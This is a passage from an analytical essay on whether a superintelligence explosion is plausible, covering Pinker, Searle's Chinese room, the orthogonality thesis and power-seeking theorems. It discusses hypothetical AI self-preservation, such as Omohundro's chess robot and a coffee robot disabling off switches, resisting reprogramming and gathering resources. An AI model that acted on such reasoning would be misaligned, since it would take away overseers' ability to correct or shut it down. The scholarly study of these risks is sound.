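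### An explosion without a single measure of intelligence

Chalmers's argument also works with a self-amplifying capacity, such as programming skill, in place of intelligence. A capacity is self-amplifying if any increase in it brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to create systems that have it. Chalmers also assumes that people can create systems with more of this capacity than they have themselves, and that a large enough increase in it always produces some increase in another capacity people care about, such as skill at physics. If these assumptions hold and there are no defeaters, both capacities explode.

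This version avoids Pinker's main objection. He accepts that gadgets exist, and Chalmers's argument requires only one that is good at designing better versions of itself. This version also avoids the comparison with superpowers, because programs that write better programs are a mechanism engineers can study. Pinker gives no reason why such a gadget would be impossible.

Pinker's theory still casts doubt on how much gains in programming would improve a machine's physics. Suppose that every doubling of programming skill adds 10% to skill at physics. A hundredfold gain in physics would then require about 48 doublings, or nearly 300 trillion times the original programming skill. That is far above the low end of Davidson and Houlden's estimates for AI software, so the explosion might end long before physics had improved that much. If gadgets are as separate as Pinker believes, the link could be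 weaker still, and the result would be a machine with superhuman skill at programming and not much else.

### Do AI abilities rise together?

So far, most abilities of language models have risen together. Alexander points out that the models best at translation also tend to be best at writing sonnets and forecasting political events, often without special training in each. He cites a study by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto in which a single factor accounted for about 80% of the variation in models' scores on benchmarks ranging from grammar to software engineering. If scores on ten benchmarks were unrelated, the best single factor would account for only about a tenth of the variation. In humans, the general intelligence factor, g, usually accounts for somewhat less than half of the variation in test scores.

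The comparison with humans overstates how general the machines' ability is, because the models in such studies range from very weak to very strong. A study that gave the same tests to small children and university professors would also find a large general factor. The Epoch Capabilities Index gives each model a single score, but this does not prove that ability is one thing. However, the index would predict performance on individual benchmarks poorly if the abilities behind them were unrelated.

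Pinker's example of the cars suggests another explanation for the common factor. Expensive cars have better engines and better sound systems because their makers spend more on every part. Similarly, the companies with the most computing power might be improving each ability separately. This is partly true, since companies pay for special training in coding and mathematics. But engineers design a car's engine and sound system separately, whereas a language model acquires many of its abilities from the same training on the same text. Pinker's picture of separate gadgets, each needing its own engineering, therefore fits language models badly. The common factor supports Chalmers less strongly, because it shows that more training improves many abilities at once, but not that a gain in programming skill alone would improve the others.

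Abilities remain very uneven within this general rise. OpenAI's agents were far better at some research jobs than at others, and the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested were much better at engineering than at choosing a direction. The forum post *Steven Pinker on ChatGPT and AGI* (2023) summarizes Pinker as believing that AI will always exceed humans at some challenges and not others. Alexander accepts that this is true today, but he expects that if models keep improving, they will eventually surpass people even at the tasks that models do worst.

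He supports this with a 2017 parody in which Ben Garfinkel and colleagues argued that machines could never be larger than humans because size has many dimensions. A snake can be longer than a person but not as tall, yet a cruise ship is bigger than either. The parody is a good answer to the claim that "more intelligent than a human" is meaningless. It does not show that AI will exceed humans in every ability, as a cruise ship does in every dimension, because that depends on AI's weakest abilities continuing to improve. Even with an 80% common factor, one or two important abilities could lag behind for years.

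### Knowledge has to be tested against the world

Pinker's best argument against a rapid rise of superintelligence is that real systems have to learn about the world one domain at a time, no faster than events happen. Reading the whole internet would not be enough, because it contains only what people have already found out. In the 2019 essay, he accuses people who fear superintelligence of confusing it with Laplace's demon, an imaginary being that knows the position and momentum of every particle and can calculate the whole future.

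Aaronson tested this with a thought experiment in which a computer simulates Albert Einstein's brain, neuron by neuron, a thousand times faster than the original. Given the physics of 1904, the simulation would discover special relativity in a few hours and general relativity a few days later. Aaronson then added fast copies of other great scientists and writers, working together, and asked whether they would not soon dominate intellectual life. Anyone who accepts the computational theory of mind, as Pinker does, has to accept that such a simulation is possible in principle.

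Pinker replied that even Einstein was not brilliant in many areas. Einstein resisted quantum mechanics, and he thought that only a world government could save mankind from destroying itself. A machine that produced such advice in seconds would not obviously be superintelligent. Pinker also argued that speed helps little in searching through possible theories, because their number grows exponentially with their complexity. Each extra binary digit in a theory's description doubles the number of candidates, so making a computer a thousand times faster would add only about ten digits to the length of the theories it could search exhaustively in the same time.

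Aaronson answered that this changes the thought experiment. The simulated Einstein does not search through every theory, because he has the real Einstein's talent for finding the promising ones and also thinks faster. Aaronson is right about this. Pinker's point about experiments is harder to answer, and Aaronson had conceded part of it when he said that the simulation would have to wait a very long subjective time for experimental results. Clinical trials and particle accelerators would run no faster. Pinker concluded that speeding up scientists a thousandfold would not speed up science a thousandfold. Deutsch agreed with him in their dialogue and called the runaway part one of the least plausible parts of the story, because improving hardware requires experiments.

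How much this slows a machine down depends on the field. Astronomers had known since the 19th century that Mercury's orbit did not quite fit Newton's theory, so an Einstein who thought faster could have used that evidence at once. But he would still have had to wait for an eclipse to test his prediction that the sun bends starlight. Mathematics needs no observations, and Alexander cites OpenAI's claim that one of its unreleased models has solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. AI research lies in between. Its experiments run on computers, so Pinker's argument becomes the dispute over whether researchers could make progress without more computing power. Like Chollet's, his argument is much stronger against an explosion in medicine than against one in AI software.

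His argument also shows that no machine could be omniscient, but few people have claimed that one could. In *A detailed critique of one section*, Émile Torres accused Pinker of attacking straw men and quoting at least two scholars out of context in the chapter on existential threats in *Enlightenment Now*. The straw man charge seems fair here, because Good and Chalmers wrote about machines far better than people at intellectual work, and such machines could still be ignorant of a great deal.

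### How Pinker's factual claims have held up

Pinker supported his theory with claims about the AI of the time, and most of them are now out of date.

| Claim | Year | Standing in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No known projects to build artificial general intelligence | 2018 | Wrong when he made it |
| Self-driving cars not ready for city streets | 2018 | Out of date |
| AI limited to problems without stepwise or abstract reasoning | 2019 | Out of date |
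| Nobody uses GPT-3 in earnest to answer email or write articles | 2022 | Out of date for its successors |
| AI that drives better than people "years if not decades away" | 2022 | A few years, in some cities |
| Larger models will probably keep making the same blunders | 2022 | Wrong about the best-known examples |

DeepMind had been trying to build general AI since 2010, and OpenAI's charter, published in April 2018, made this its aim. Pinker had added "as far as I know", but these were two of the best-known laboratories in the field. His description of AI systems in *Enlightenment Now* as idiot savants was much closer to the truth. A photo-captioning program of the time labelled a picture of an impending plane crash as an aeroplane parked on the tarmac. The description no longer fits, because a single model in 2026 can write programs, translate and prove theorems. In a 2019 list of AI's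 limits, Pinker also wrote that it worked only where success could be measured immediately and precisely. METR's results on messier tasks suggest that this is still partly true.

Aaronson thought in July 2022 that the best self-driving prototypes, such as Waymo's, were already almost as safe as human drivers, at least in a city the company had mapped in detail. By 2025 Waymo was carrying paying passengers without a driver in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles, and its own studies found that its cars had fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. The cars still operate only in areas the company has prepared. Pinker was also right that success would come from engineering aimed at driving, not from building a machine with a high IQ.

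The blunders were a direct test of whether bigger models would become more capable. One question was how many trophies are on a table if someone puts down two and then adds another. Alexander recalls predicting that later models would get such questions right, while Pinker doubted it. GPT-4 answered correctly. In 2023, Pinker pointed to a model that could not work out that someone alive in the morning and evening was also alive in the afternoon, and he doubted that progress would be exponential. Alexander argues that progress will eventually level off, but that nobody has given a good reason to expect this to happen just below human level.

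In September 2026, Pinker declined Alexander's invitation to a public debate and replied with an open letter in the magazine *Quillette*. According to IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程* (2026), he admitted that he had underestimated how capable language models would become. He still kept his theory. Alexander quotes the letter as describing any intelligent system as a mechanism that is good at some problems but not others and can learn about the world only through observation and experiment. The AI risks he now takes seriously are bioterrorism, cyberattacks and agents without adequate constraints. A system could pose any of these risks while being worse than people at many other things, so he can worry about them without believing in superintelligence.

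## Why does Searle say computers cannot want anything?

John Searle thought that a computer cannot want anything because wanting requires consciousness, and running a program is not enough to make a machine conscious. He was a philosopher at the University of California, Berkeley, and died in September 2025, as Quillette's *Do Androids Dream?* (2025) reports. Unlike Pinker, who doubts that machines will surpass people at everything, Searle was willing to assume that computers would do everything Kurzweil predicted, but he denied that this would give them minds. If he was right, no computer will decide to destroy humanity, but computers could still become far better than people at designing computers.

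### The argument against Bostrom

Searle applied this view to superintelligence in "What Your Computer Can't Know", which appeared in The New York Review of Books in October 2014 and reviewed Bostrom's *Superintelligence* with another book. MIRI's *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015), a reply from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, quotes the main passages. Searle took Bostrom to be warning that superintelligent computers might rise up and kill everyone. He answered that such machines would literally have "no intelligence, no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency". His argument has four premises:

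1. The computation in a machine is observer-relative, meaning that it exists only because people treat what the machine does as computation.
2. Nothing observer-relative can give a machine consciousness, or beliefs and desires of its own.
3. Real motivation requires consciousness, and nothing else about a computer would make it conscious.
4. A machine could set out to destroy people only if it had real motivation.

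It follows that no computer can set out to destroy people. Searle accepted that a person could program robots to kill every human they recognized, but he denied that computers would do so from motives of their own.

Money is Searle's usual example of something observer-relative. A banknote has its chemical properties whatever anyone thinks, but it is money only because people treat it as money. People can still be wrong about its value, for example by saying a ten-dollar note is worth twenty. Searle thought machine computation was observer-relative too. In a passage quoted in *Searle almost blows it on computational intelligence, almost, but not quite [biology]* (2017), he wrote that when he adds 2 and 2, the addition really happens in his mind. In a pocket calculator, there are only changing electrical states, which people have arranged so that they can read the result as a sum.

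### The Chinese room

The argument depends on a thought experiment from Searle's paper *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980). Roger Schank's group at Yale had written a program that answered questions about simple stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. If asked whether he ate it, a person would say no, although this is not in the story. The program could give similar answers, and some researchers claimed that such a program literally understood the story.

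Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room, doing the program's work by hand. He receives batches of Chinese writing and rules in English that tell him which symbols to hand back, and he identifies the symbols only by their shapes. The people outside call the batches a script, a story and some questions, and they call what he returns answers. If the rules are good enough, his answers are as good as a native speaker's. He also answers questions about English stories equally well, but he understands those stories and not a word of the Chinese ones. He has everything the program could give a computer, so Searle concludes that running the program cannot be enough for understanding.

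Searle concludes that syntax, the rules for manipulating symbols, is not sufficient for semantics, what the symbols mean. This matters for motivation because a desire is always for something. Philosophers call this property of being about something intentionality. A machine whose symbols meant nothing to it could not want money or power, or want people dead.

Searle thought that connecting the program to the world would not make it understand anything. Suppose the computer controls a robot with a camera and legs. The man in the room could do the computer's job without knowing that some of his symbols come from a camera and others move the legs, and he would still understand only the rules. Searle also denied that neural networks are different, because a symbol-manipulating machine can carry out any computation that a neural network can. Today's language models are neural networks, so his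 argument applies to them however well they write.

The best-known objection is the systems reply, which attributes understanding to the whole system of man, rules and paper. Searle answered that the man could memorize the rules, do all the steps in his head and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still would not understand Chinese. Some critics replied that he would contain two subsystems, one that understands English and one that understands Chinese. Searle thought this absurd, because the Chinese subsystem would contain only rules for which squiggle follows which. He added that if processing information were enough for understanding, a stomach would understand things too.

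His answer assumes that if anything inside the man understood Chinese, the man would know about it. That is doubtful, since people are unaware of much of what their brains do. The scale of the task also makes our intuitions unreliable. A language model with 100 billion parameters does roughly 200 billion calculations for each word or part of a word, so a man doing one a second would need more than 6,000 years for each. Searle could reply that speed makes no difference in principle. His critics have little evidence that the system understands except its good answers, and the dispute is about whether those are enough. The thought experiment shows that fluent answers do not prove understanding, but not that a computer could never understand.

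### Does computation exist only for an observer?

Searle later went further in a 1990 letter to The New York Review of Books. He wrote that the Chinese room had shown that semantics is not intrinsic to syntax, and that "syntax is not intrinsic to physics" either. Computing means manipulating symbols, he argued, and nothing is a symbol because of its physical properties alone. People could assign 0s and 1s to the states of almost anything, so molecules, solar systems and beer cans are all digital computers in a trivial sense.

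Searle imagined a computer made of beer cans, wires and windmills that copied the pattern of activity in a human brain. To simulate cocaine, which affects how brain cells take up a chemical messenger, he pictured ping-pong balls hitting the cans in the corresponding pattern. No neurobiologist would think that this made the beer cans feel high.

The letter was a reply to the biologist John Maynard Smith, who objected that being able to describe something as a computer does not make it one. He pointed out that a computer can simulate digestion, but nobody can use a stomach to simulate the weather. A calculator gives the right answer to any sum someone enters because its circuits change state in the right way when the numbers change. People decide what its symbols stand for, but not whether its circuits respond this way.

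The philosopher Luciano Floridi, whose book Searle reviewed along with Bostrom's, made a similar point about information in his own letter to The New York Review of Books. Whether something is food depends on both the substance and the animal eating it, yet sand is never food. Information might likewise depend on both a message and a receiver, without existing only in the receiver's mind. Searle replied by restating his position that all information either exists in conscious minds or derives from them, as in books and temperature gauges, but he did not address the food example.

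Even if all machine computation is observer-relative, this doesn't show that computers lack consciousness. Searle agreed that people can describe the brain as a computer too, and the brain is conscious. His argument shows at most that if a computer were conscious, its program would not be the reason. To rule out consciousness from any other source, he needs evidence about what causes it. In a 1999 review in The New York Review of Books, he admitted that he could not prove that a computer, or his chair, was not conscious. He dismissed both possibilities on neurobiological grounds, but described the science of consciousness as in its infancy.

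### Deep Blue and two kinds of intelligence

That review was of Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, and much of it concerned Deep Blue, the IBM computer that had beaten the world chess champion Garry Kasparov. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second. It looked 12 moves ahead, and as many as 40 in some positions, counting each side's turn as a move. A function with about 8,000 factors scored each final position, and the computer chose the move that led to the highest score. Kasparov was consciously studying a board and planning a strategy. Searle concluded that only Kasparov was literally playing chess, and that his real opponents were Deep Blue's engineers.

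Searle supported this with a chess version of the Chinese room. A man who has never heard of chess receives meaningless symbols, looks up what to do in a rule book and hands back more symbols. If the book is good enough, he wins without understanding chess, and an opponent who had bet on the game would still lose the money.

Searle distinguished two senses of "intelligence". The psychological sense depends on mental processes, and in that sense he considered himself more intelligent than his dog and a computer not intelligent at all. In the observer-relative sense, a chess computer can be more intelligent than Kasparov because it produces better results. Searle called this second use metaphorical but "perfectly legitimate".

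The singularity hypothesis needs only the observer-relative sense, because Chalmers measures intelligence by behaviour and so all three of his premises are about what machines do. In the discussion thread *Searle vs Bostrom* (Forumite, 2022), one participant quotes Chalmers on this point to argue that Searle's objections have little to do with the dangers of AI. Unlike Searle, Chalmers thinks that copying a brain's computational structure would copy its consciousness, but his argument for a singularity does not depend on this.

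### What Searle conceded

Searle made two large concessions in 2014. The first was that behaviour is enough "for many purposes". If a computer can fly aeroplanes, drive cars and win at chess, he asked, who cares whether it is conscious? The same seems true of designing a better computer, because a factory can use a good chip design whether or not the designer understood it.

Searle's comparison between minds and stomachs fails here too. He thought a computer simulation of consciousness was no more real than a simulation of digestion, which cannot digest a pizza. But a good enough simulation can do work whose product is information. For example, a program that simulates an engineer designing a chip produces a chip design.

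He also conceded that people might one day build a machine that thinks. Such a machine would have to reproduce the brain's causal powers, meaning whatever the brain does physically to produce consciousness. An artificial heart pumps blood without containing muscle, so an artificial brain might not need neurons. His conclusion therefore applies only to machines that have nothing but a program to make them conscious. If someone built an artificial brain with those causal powers, Searle would have no reason to deny that it could want things, including harmful things.

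The Hedgehog Review's *John Searle and the Threat of Artificial Intelligence* (2014) questions the comparison with the heart. An artificial heart pumps blood but does not skip a beat in a moment of terror, so it duplicates only one aspect of a heart. Whether a copy is good enough depends on what people want it for. A machine built for companionship might need consciousness to count as a real companion, while one built for research would need only to make discoveries.

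### Desire, goals and malice

Searle thought consciousness mattered to the danger from superintelligence because malice is a threat only if it is real. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard disagreed in *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"* (2014), arguing that the danger lies in what a system does. Self-driving cars can kill people without being conscious, which is why Google worked so hard on their safety. Computers that ran the whole world economy would be far more dangerous. Hibbard also expected people to use superintelligent machines as tools for competing with one another, and to become careless about the risks.

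Literal desire, goal-directed behaviour and malice are easy to confuse in this dispute. A literal desire, in Searle's sense, is a conscious state or one that could become conscious. Goal-directed behaviour only requires a system to choose actions that lead to a certain result and to adjust them when circumstances change. Malice is a desire to harm someone. The main arguments about risk rely on different assumptions about the machine.

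| Risk argument | What the machine must have |
|---|---|
| A machine comes to hate people and attacks them | Malice, and therefore literal desire |
| A machine harms people while pursuing some other goal | Goal-directed behaviour |
| Faulty software does damage before anyone can stop it | Neither a desire nor a goal |
| A person uses a machine to kill | The ability to do it, since the person supplies the motive |
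| People mistreat machines that can suffer | Consciousness |

Searle's argument refutes only the fear of a machine that hates people, which is common in films. Bostrom worried instead about a system that was very good at planning and treated people as obstacles or resources. Scientific American illustrates this with a robot whose only task is to fetch coffee. It would have a reason to disable its off switch, because it could not fetch the coffee if someone turned it off. MIRI points out that Bostrom's definition of superintelligence leaves open whether it is conscious. In a footnote, Bostrom wrote that a machine could have true intentionality, but that this seemed irrelevant to his book.

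Software can cause damage without even this much. In 2012, defective trading software at Knight Capital made millions of unintended trades in 45 minutes and cost the firm $440 million.

Searle might argue that a system without real desires can only carry out its programmers' wishes. The mathematician Olle Häggström replies to this in *Does the 'Chinese room' argument preclude a robot uprising?*. He grants that computers have no real desires and calls whatever plays the same part in their behaviour "z-desires". The "z" stands for zombie, which philosophers use for a being that acts like a person but has no experience. Chess programs adjust their own scoring functions by playing many games against themselves. One of them might learn to place both its rooks on the same file in certain positions, although no programmer told it to. On Searle's view, the program has only a z-desire to put the rooks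 there, but it still puts them there.

A superintelligent machine could similarly form a z-desire to eliminate people because they were in its way. Searle's phrase "on their own" therefore covers both acting from conscious motives, which computers may be unable to do, and acting in ways that nobody chose for them, which they can already do.

### Does consciousness require biology?

The premise that computers are not conscious is the most uncertain part of Searle's argument. Peter Levine, who is sympathetic to the argument, notes in *John Searle explains why computers will not become our overlords* that Searle did not directly answer people who think consciousness arises from any sufficiently complex information processing. Levine answers that a mouse feels fear and desire while his laptop does not. The comparison is weak because a mouse's brain is complex, with about 70 million neurons working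 at the same time.

More recent writers who think consciousness depends on biology have tried to identify what computers lack. Farisco, Evers and Changeux (2024) looked at how the human brain evolved and identified features of its structure and function that seem essential to humanlike consciousness. In 2025 the neuroscientist Anil Seth argued in the journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* that consciousness probably depends on being alive. He considers conscious AI unlikely if development continues on its present course, but more plausible if machines become more like brains or living things.

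Blanquivioletas' *Confirmed by researchers—the brain does not function like a computer* describes biological computationalism, the view that Borjan Milinkovic and Jaan Aru defend. They think the brain computes, but that its computation is inseparable from its physical matter, so it has no software that could run on another machine. Searle held that no computation is enough for consciousness, whereas Milinkovic and Aru think the right kind might be, but that digital computers do not perform it. Despite its headline, the article reports a theory, not a confirmed finding.

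In 2023, Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and 17 other researchers drew up a list of indicators of consciousness based on leading scientific theories. UX Magazine's *Why Computers Can't Be Conscious*, which disagrees with them, quotes their conclusion that there are "no obvious technical barriers" to building AI that has these indicators. However, their working assumption was that the right computations are enough for consciousness, which Searle denied. Their list therefore cannot show that Searle was wrong, though it can help someone who accepts that assumption to assess a machine.

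Every creature we know to be conscious is alive, has a nervous system and processes a lot of information. We cannot tell from these cases which of the three matters for consciousness, and there is no agreed test for consciousness in a machine. Searle may therefore be right that computers have no experiences, but he was more confident than the evidence justifies.

It is also unclear whether desire always needs consciousness. People explain what a company does by saying it wants a larger market share, though few think the company itself has experiences. Searle would call this a useful metaphor for predicting what the company will do, and the same metaphor would be useful for predicting what a superintelligent machine will do.

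### If Searle is right about minds

Whether Searle is right about minds makes little difference to how likely a singularity is. The estimates of returns to research effort measure how quickly software improves, whether or not it understands anything. None of the bottlenecks, from chip factories to slow experiments, depends on understanding either.

Searle's view would make a singularity less likely if only a conscious being could do some part of AI research. MIRI accepts that nobody can rule this out, because we do not know what consciousness does for human thinking. Searle's argument does not predict the poor judgment that Kirgis and colleagues found in AI agents, though it might look like a sign of such a limit, because the man in the Chinese room answers as well as a native speaker. In his 1990 letter, Searle wrote that people should in principle be able to build computers that exceed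 humans in many kinds of activity. He called the human brain in many respects a fairly primitive device that had evolved for the life of hunter-gatherers.

A computer without desires would not start improving itself out of a wish to be more intelligent. People would have to set it to work, as AI companies already do. Searle's view also removes one possible obstacle to self-improvement, Good's selfish machine that does not want to design its own replacement. A machine with no self-interest could not object to being replaced, although it might still resist if it behaved as if it had a goal.

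## Would a superintelligent machine share human goals?

Whether a superintelligent machine would share human goals depends on which goals people manage to give it and whether it keeps them. Intelligence makes a machine better at reaching its goals but probably does not determine what those goals are. A machine's "goal" here means whatever its behaviour is directed towards, whether or not the machine wants anything in Searle's sense.

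### What "human goals" could mean

People's goals can be their instructions, wishes, interests or moral values, and these often conflict. Suppose a smoker who is trying to quit tells a household machine to order cigarettes. Obeying him would go against his considered wish to stop and his interest in staying healthy. If he plans to pay with his sister's bank card without asking her, the machine also has a moral reason to refuse. Whatever it does, it will go against his goals in at least one of these senses.

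People also disagree with one another, so a machine that served one government perfectly could be a disaster for everyone else. Chalmers distinguishes between subjective value, which is how good an outcome is for someone and the people they care about, and objective value, which is how good it is from a neutral standpoint. Replacing humanity with nonhuman minds would plausibly be subjectively bad, but someone who thinks the value of a life depends on its intelligence and complexity could still call it objectively good.

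Chalmers suggests building machines that value human survival and well-being, obedience to human commands, and much of what people value, such as peace and justice. A machine that valued the fulfilment of human values, whatever they are, might change those values to make them easier to fulfil. If it instead directly valued the same things as people, it might compete with people for them. If a powerful machine valued scientific progress and was neutral about human existence, Chalmers would not expect humans to survive in the long run.

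Robin Hanson thinks it is more important for machines to obey the law than to share our values. Chalmers replies that machines much more powerful than people would have little incentive to obey human laws, and that the machines' own laws might protect us no better than ours protect ants.

### The orthogonality thesis

The orthogonality thesis is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. A final goal is one an agent pursues for its own sake, while an instrumental goal is a means to something else. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) pictures intelligence and final goals as two axes at right angles, with a possible agent at almost every point on the graph.

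Bostrom defines intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, and this skill can serve any goal. A machine that could work out how to cure a disease could use the same skills to count grains of sand or make as many paperclips as possible. Bostrom thinks such goals seem absurd for an intelligent being because we generalize from humans, who are all very similar compared with the full range of possible minds. Even an alien would probably care about food, injury or its offspring because it would have evolved, but a machine need not care about any of them.

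Bostrom allows for a few exceptions. A very simple system might not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and a machine with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

The thesis fits well with David Hume's view that beliefs alone cannot move anyone to act, because action also requires a desire. If Hume was right, a machine could learn every fact about right and wrong without changing what it pursued. Bostrom argues that the thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong. A machine might have other desires strong enough to override any belief that motivates by itself. It might also become extremely intelligent without acquiring such beliefs, or be so alien that it had nothing like beliefs and desires.

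Some philosophers would say a being with absurd goals is irrational. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future suffering except when it falls on a Tuesday, so he would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain on Wednesday. Bostrom takes no position on whether this man is irrational. The man could still be excellent at planning, which is the ability that would make a machine powerful.

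The orthogonality thesis is about which machines are possible. Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, defends a narrower version by arguing that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals could physically exist. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that people often treat this possibility as if it showed that hostile AI was likely. The objection is fair, because showing that such agents could exist does not establish how likely they are.

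Bostrom claims that a machine that only calculates digits of pi would probably be easier to build than one with humanlike values. This was plausible in 2012, when many people expected programmers to write a machine's goals by hand. It is less obvious for systems that learn from human writing.

### Would a more rational machine be more moral?

Immanuel Kant, unlike Hume, thought that some values are more rational than others and that a fully rational being would be fully moral. Chalmers points out that if Kant was right, and if intelligence and rationality increase together, an intelligence explosion would bring a "morality explosion". Superintelligent machines would then presumably be benign. People would also find it harder to choose the machines' values in advance, because a later machine might reject those values as irrational.

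Chalmers gives several reasons why greater intelligence might not make a machine more moral. Intelligence may not bring rationality with it, or Kant may have been describing a special kind of rationality that already includes morality. Intelligence could also influence a machine's values without making them more moral. Chalmers leans towards Hume's view that values are independent of intelligence, but he is not certain.

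Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, make a related objection to the usual argument that AI threatens human survival. They give the argument two premises: superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and any level of intelligence can go with any goals. They accept both premises but think the conclusion doesn't follow, because "intelligence" means something different in each. In the first, they take it to mean general intelligence, which is like human intelligence but greater. In the second, they take it to mean only instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a given end.

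Müller and Cannon imagine a superintelligent program that plays Go. People who accept the argument that superintelligence is dangerous expect the program to realize that it cannot win if someone turns it off, and that killing all humans would improve its chances. Müller and Cannon ask why it would not also realize that some things matter more than winning at Go. Real Go programs have no information about the world beyond the board. To become dangerous, a program would have to consider its wider situation, and they see no reason why it would then be unable to reconsider its goal. People can reconsider theirs: someone brought up to count grains of sand could decide that it was a waste of time.

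In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) replies that the machine could consider changing its goal and decide against it. It needs a standard to judge whether another goal would be better, and its present goal is the only one it has. If a machine that wanted only paperclips considered preserving ecosystems, it would judge the change by how many paperclips would result. It could also understand that killing everyone would break the Ten Commandments and not care. Häggström concludes that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises.

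This reply keeps the argument consistent, but it assumes that the machine judges everything by one fixed final goal. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent machine could not give up paperclips for something better. Häggström answered that if it did, its final goal all along had been to make paperclips until it found something worthier. This is true by definition, so we can't use it to predict which of the two goals a real machine would have. Many people have no single final goal, and a machine might not have one either.

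Häggström also says that intelligence would make a machine moral only if there were an objective moral truth, any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover it, and discovering it would move the agent to act on it. Philosophers dispute all three claims. If each independently had an even chance of being true, the chance of all three being true would be one in eight.

Even if all three claims were true, people might not be safe. If morality required maximizing pleasure, a moral machine might turn all matter, including human bodies, into whatever arrangement produced the most pleasure per kilogram. Häggström doubts that the three claims are all true, but accepts that the possibility that they are somewhat reduces the risk.

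### Why different goals could lead to the same behaviour

Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals would seek the same means, such as resources and self-preservation. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro illustrated this with a chess-playing robot in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008).

Suppose a robot's only goal is to play as many good games of chess as possible. It plays 1,000 a year and could run for ten years, but its owner plans to switch it off after one. It will play 1,000 games if it lets this happen and 10,000 if it prevents it. Like the coffee-fetching robot, it has a reason to stay on even without a fear of death. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) wrote that his nine-year-old nephew easily understood this logic.

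A robot whose goal is to play chess would have a reason to stop its owner from reprogramming it to play draughts, because the change would work against that goal. According to *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), the robot would also benefit from more computing power, money for chess books and tutors, and copies of itself in different places in case one was destroyed. A machine built to prove theorems could use most of these things too, so machines with such different goals might behave similarly.

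The example assumes that the robot's goal extends into the future and has no upper limit, and that the robot cares about nothing else. It also assumes that the robot knows about its owner and its switch and can affect them. A robot that aimed to play well only while its owner left it on would have no reason to resist being switched off. Omohundro called these tendencies "drives" and thought they would appear unless designers explicitly counteracted them.

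Bostrom's list of widely useful aims includes survival, keeping one's final goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. He thinks calling these aims "drives" wrongly suggests an inner urge. People have no drive to fill in their tax returns, for example, but most have good reasons to do it.

A modest goal does not always remove the danger. If a machine had to make exactly 32 paperclips, it could keep acquiring resources to recheck the count, as long as doing so did not conflict with its other goals. A machine that only calculated digits of pi might treat people as a threat, or as material for building more computers.

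### What the theorems on power-seeking prove

Mathematicians and computer scientists have tried to prove that gaining power is useful for most goals. In the best-known work, from 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues studied an ideal agent that always chooses the best course of action for its goal, and asked which choices would be best for most of the goals it might have.

Suppose the agent can either shut down, which leads to one final outcome, or stay on and choose among nine others. If each of the ten outcomes is equally likely to be its favourite, staying on is the better choice nine times out of ten. The theorems extend this counting to more complicated situations. When one choice keeps more outcomes open than another, and the outcomes are similar enough in structure, that choice is better for most goals.

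"Power" in these results means roughly the ability to reach many outcomes, which need not involve controlling other people. The results also assume that the agent knows how its environment works, chooses perfectly, and could have any of a wide range of goals that, taken together, don't favour particular outcomes. They do not show that training produces goals of this kind, or that harming people would leave the agent able to reach more outcomes.

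Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, tests Bostrom's list using decision theory. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia and picks her desires at random from all possible desires. He first considers a single decision between two actions. If we know nothing else about her desires, she is just as likely to prefer either one. When there are more options or a series of decisions, he finds three biases in her choices:

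- She favours actions that leave less to chance.
- She favours actions that allow her more choices later.
- In many situations, she favours keeping her present desires.

The third bias supports one item on Bostrom's list. Suppose Sia can either keep her desires and then choose between two prizes, A and B, or change her desires so that she will choose A. She could end up with A and her old desires, B and her old desires, or A and new desires. If each outcome is equally likely to be her favourite, she keeps her desires two times out of three.

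Gallow found no general bias towards survival, greater intelligence, technology or resources. A preference for having more choices can even make Sia take risks with her life. Suppose she can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if she survives. Many possible plans begin with a round of roulette and only one begins with the safe option, so if her desires are random, she will usually prefer roulette.

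His other objection is that something can be useful without being worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would help most people achieve their goals, but few try to become one, because of the effort and the risk of failure. If Sia only wanted to deliver a carton of milk as soon as possible, acquiring an army first would delay the delivery. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* likewise separates the claim that certain things would help an agent from the claim that the agent would pursue them.

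Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that Bostrom needs to explain what it means for an action to "promote" a goal. The action might make success more likely, or it might fit the goal in some other way. Sharadin thinks neither explanation leads to dangerous convergence.

How strongly an agent wants power also matters. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare AI systems with countries, which often seek power without wiping out all their rivals, perhaps because they care at least a little about people elsewhere.

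Gallow's results are a good reason to doubt that catastrophe follows from intelligence alone, but the random desires he studies are unlike most goals that people would recognize. He assumes that we can't infer how much Sia likes one possible world from how much she likes any other. Even if we knew that she loved a world with a million paperclips, we couldn't infer how much she would like one with a million and one. Ordinary goals have more structure. If a machine always prefers more paperclips, for example, extra resources will usually help it. Gallow thinks a machine trained for a task may be more likely to want to do that task than to want something random, and he calls for empirical work on which desires AI systems are likely to have.

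### Pinker on the desire to dominate

In *Enlightenment Now*, Pinker accuses people who fear a machine takeover of confusing intelligence with motivation. By his definition, intelligence helps achieve a goal but does not supply one. He argues that humans want to dominate rivals and acquire resources because they evolved through natural selection, which is competitive, and that engineers need not build these desires into machines.

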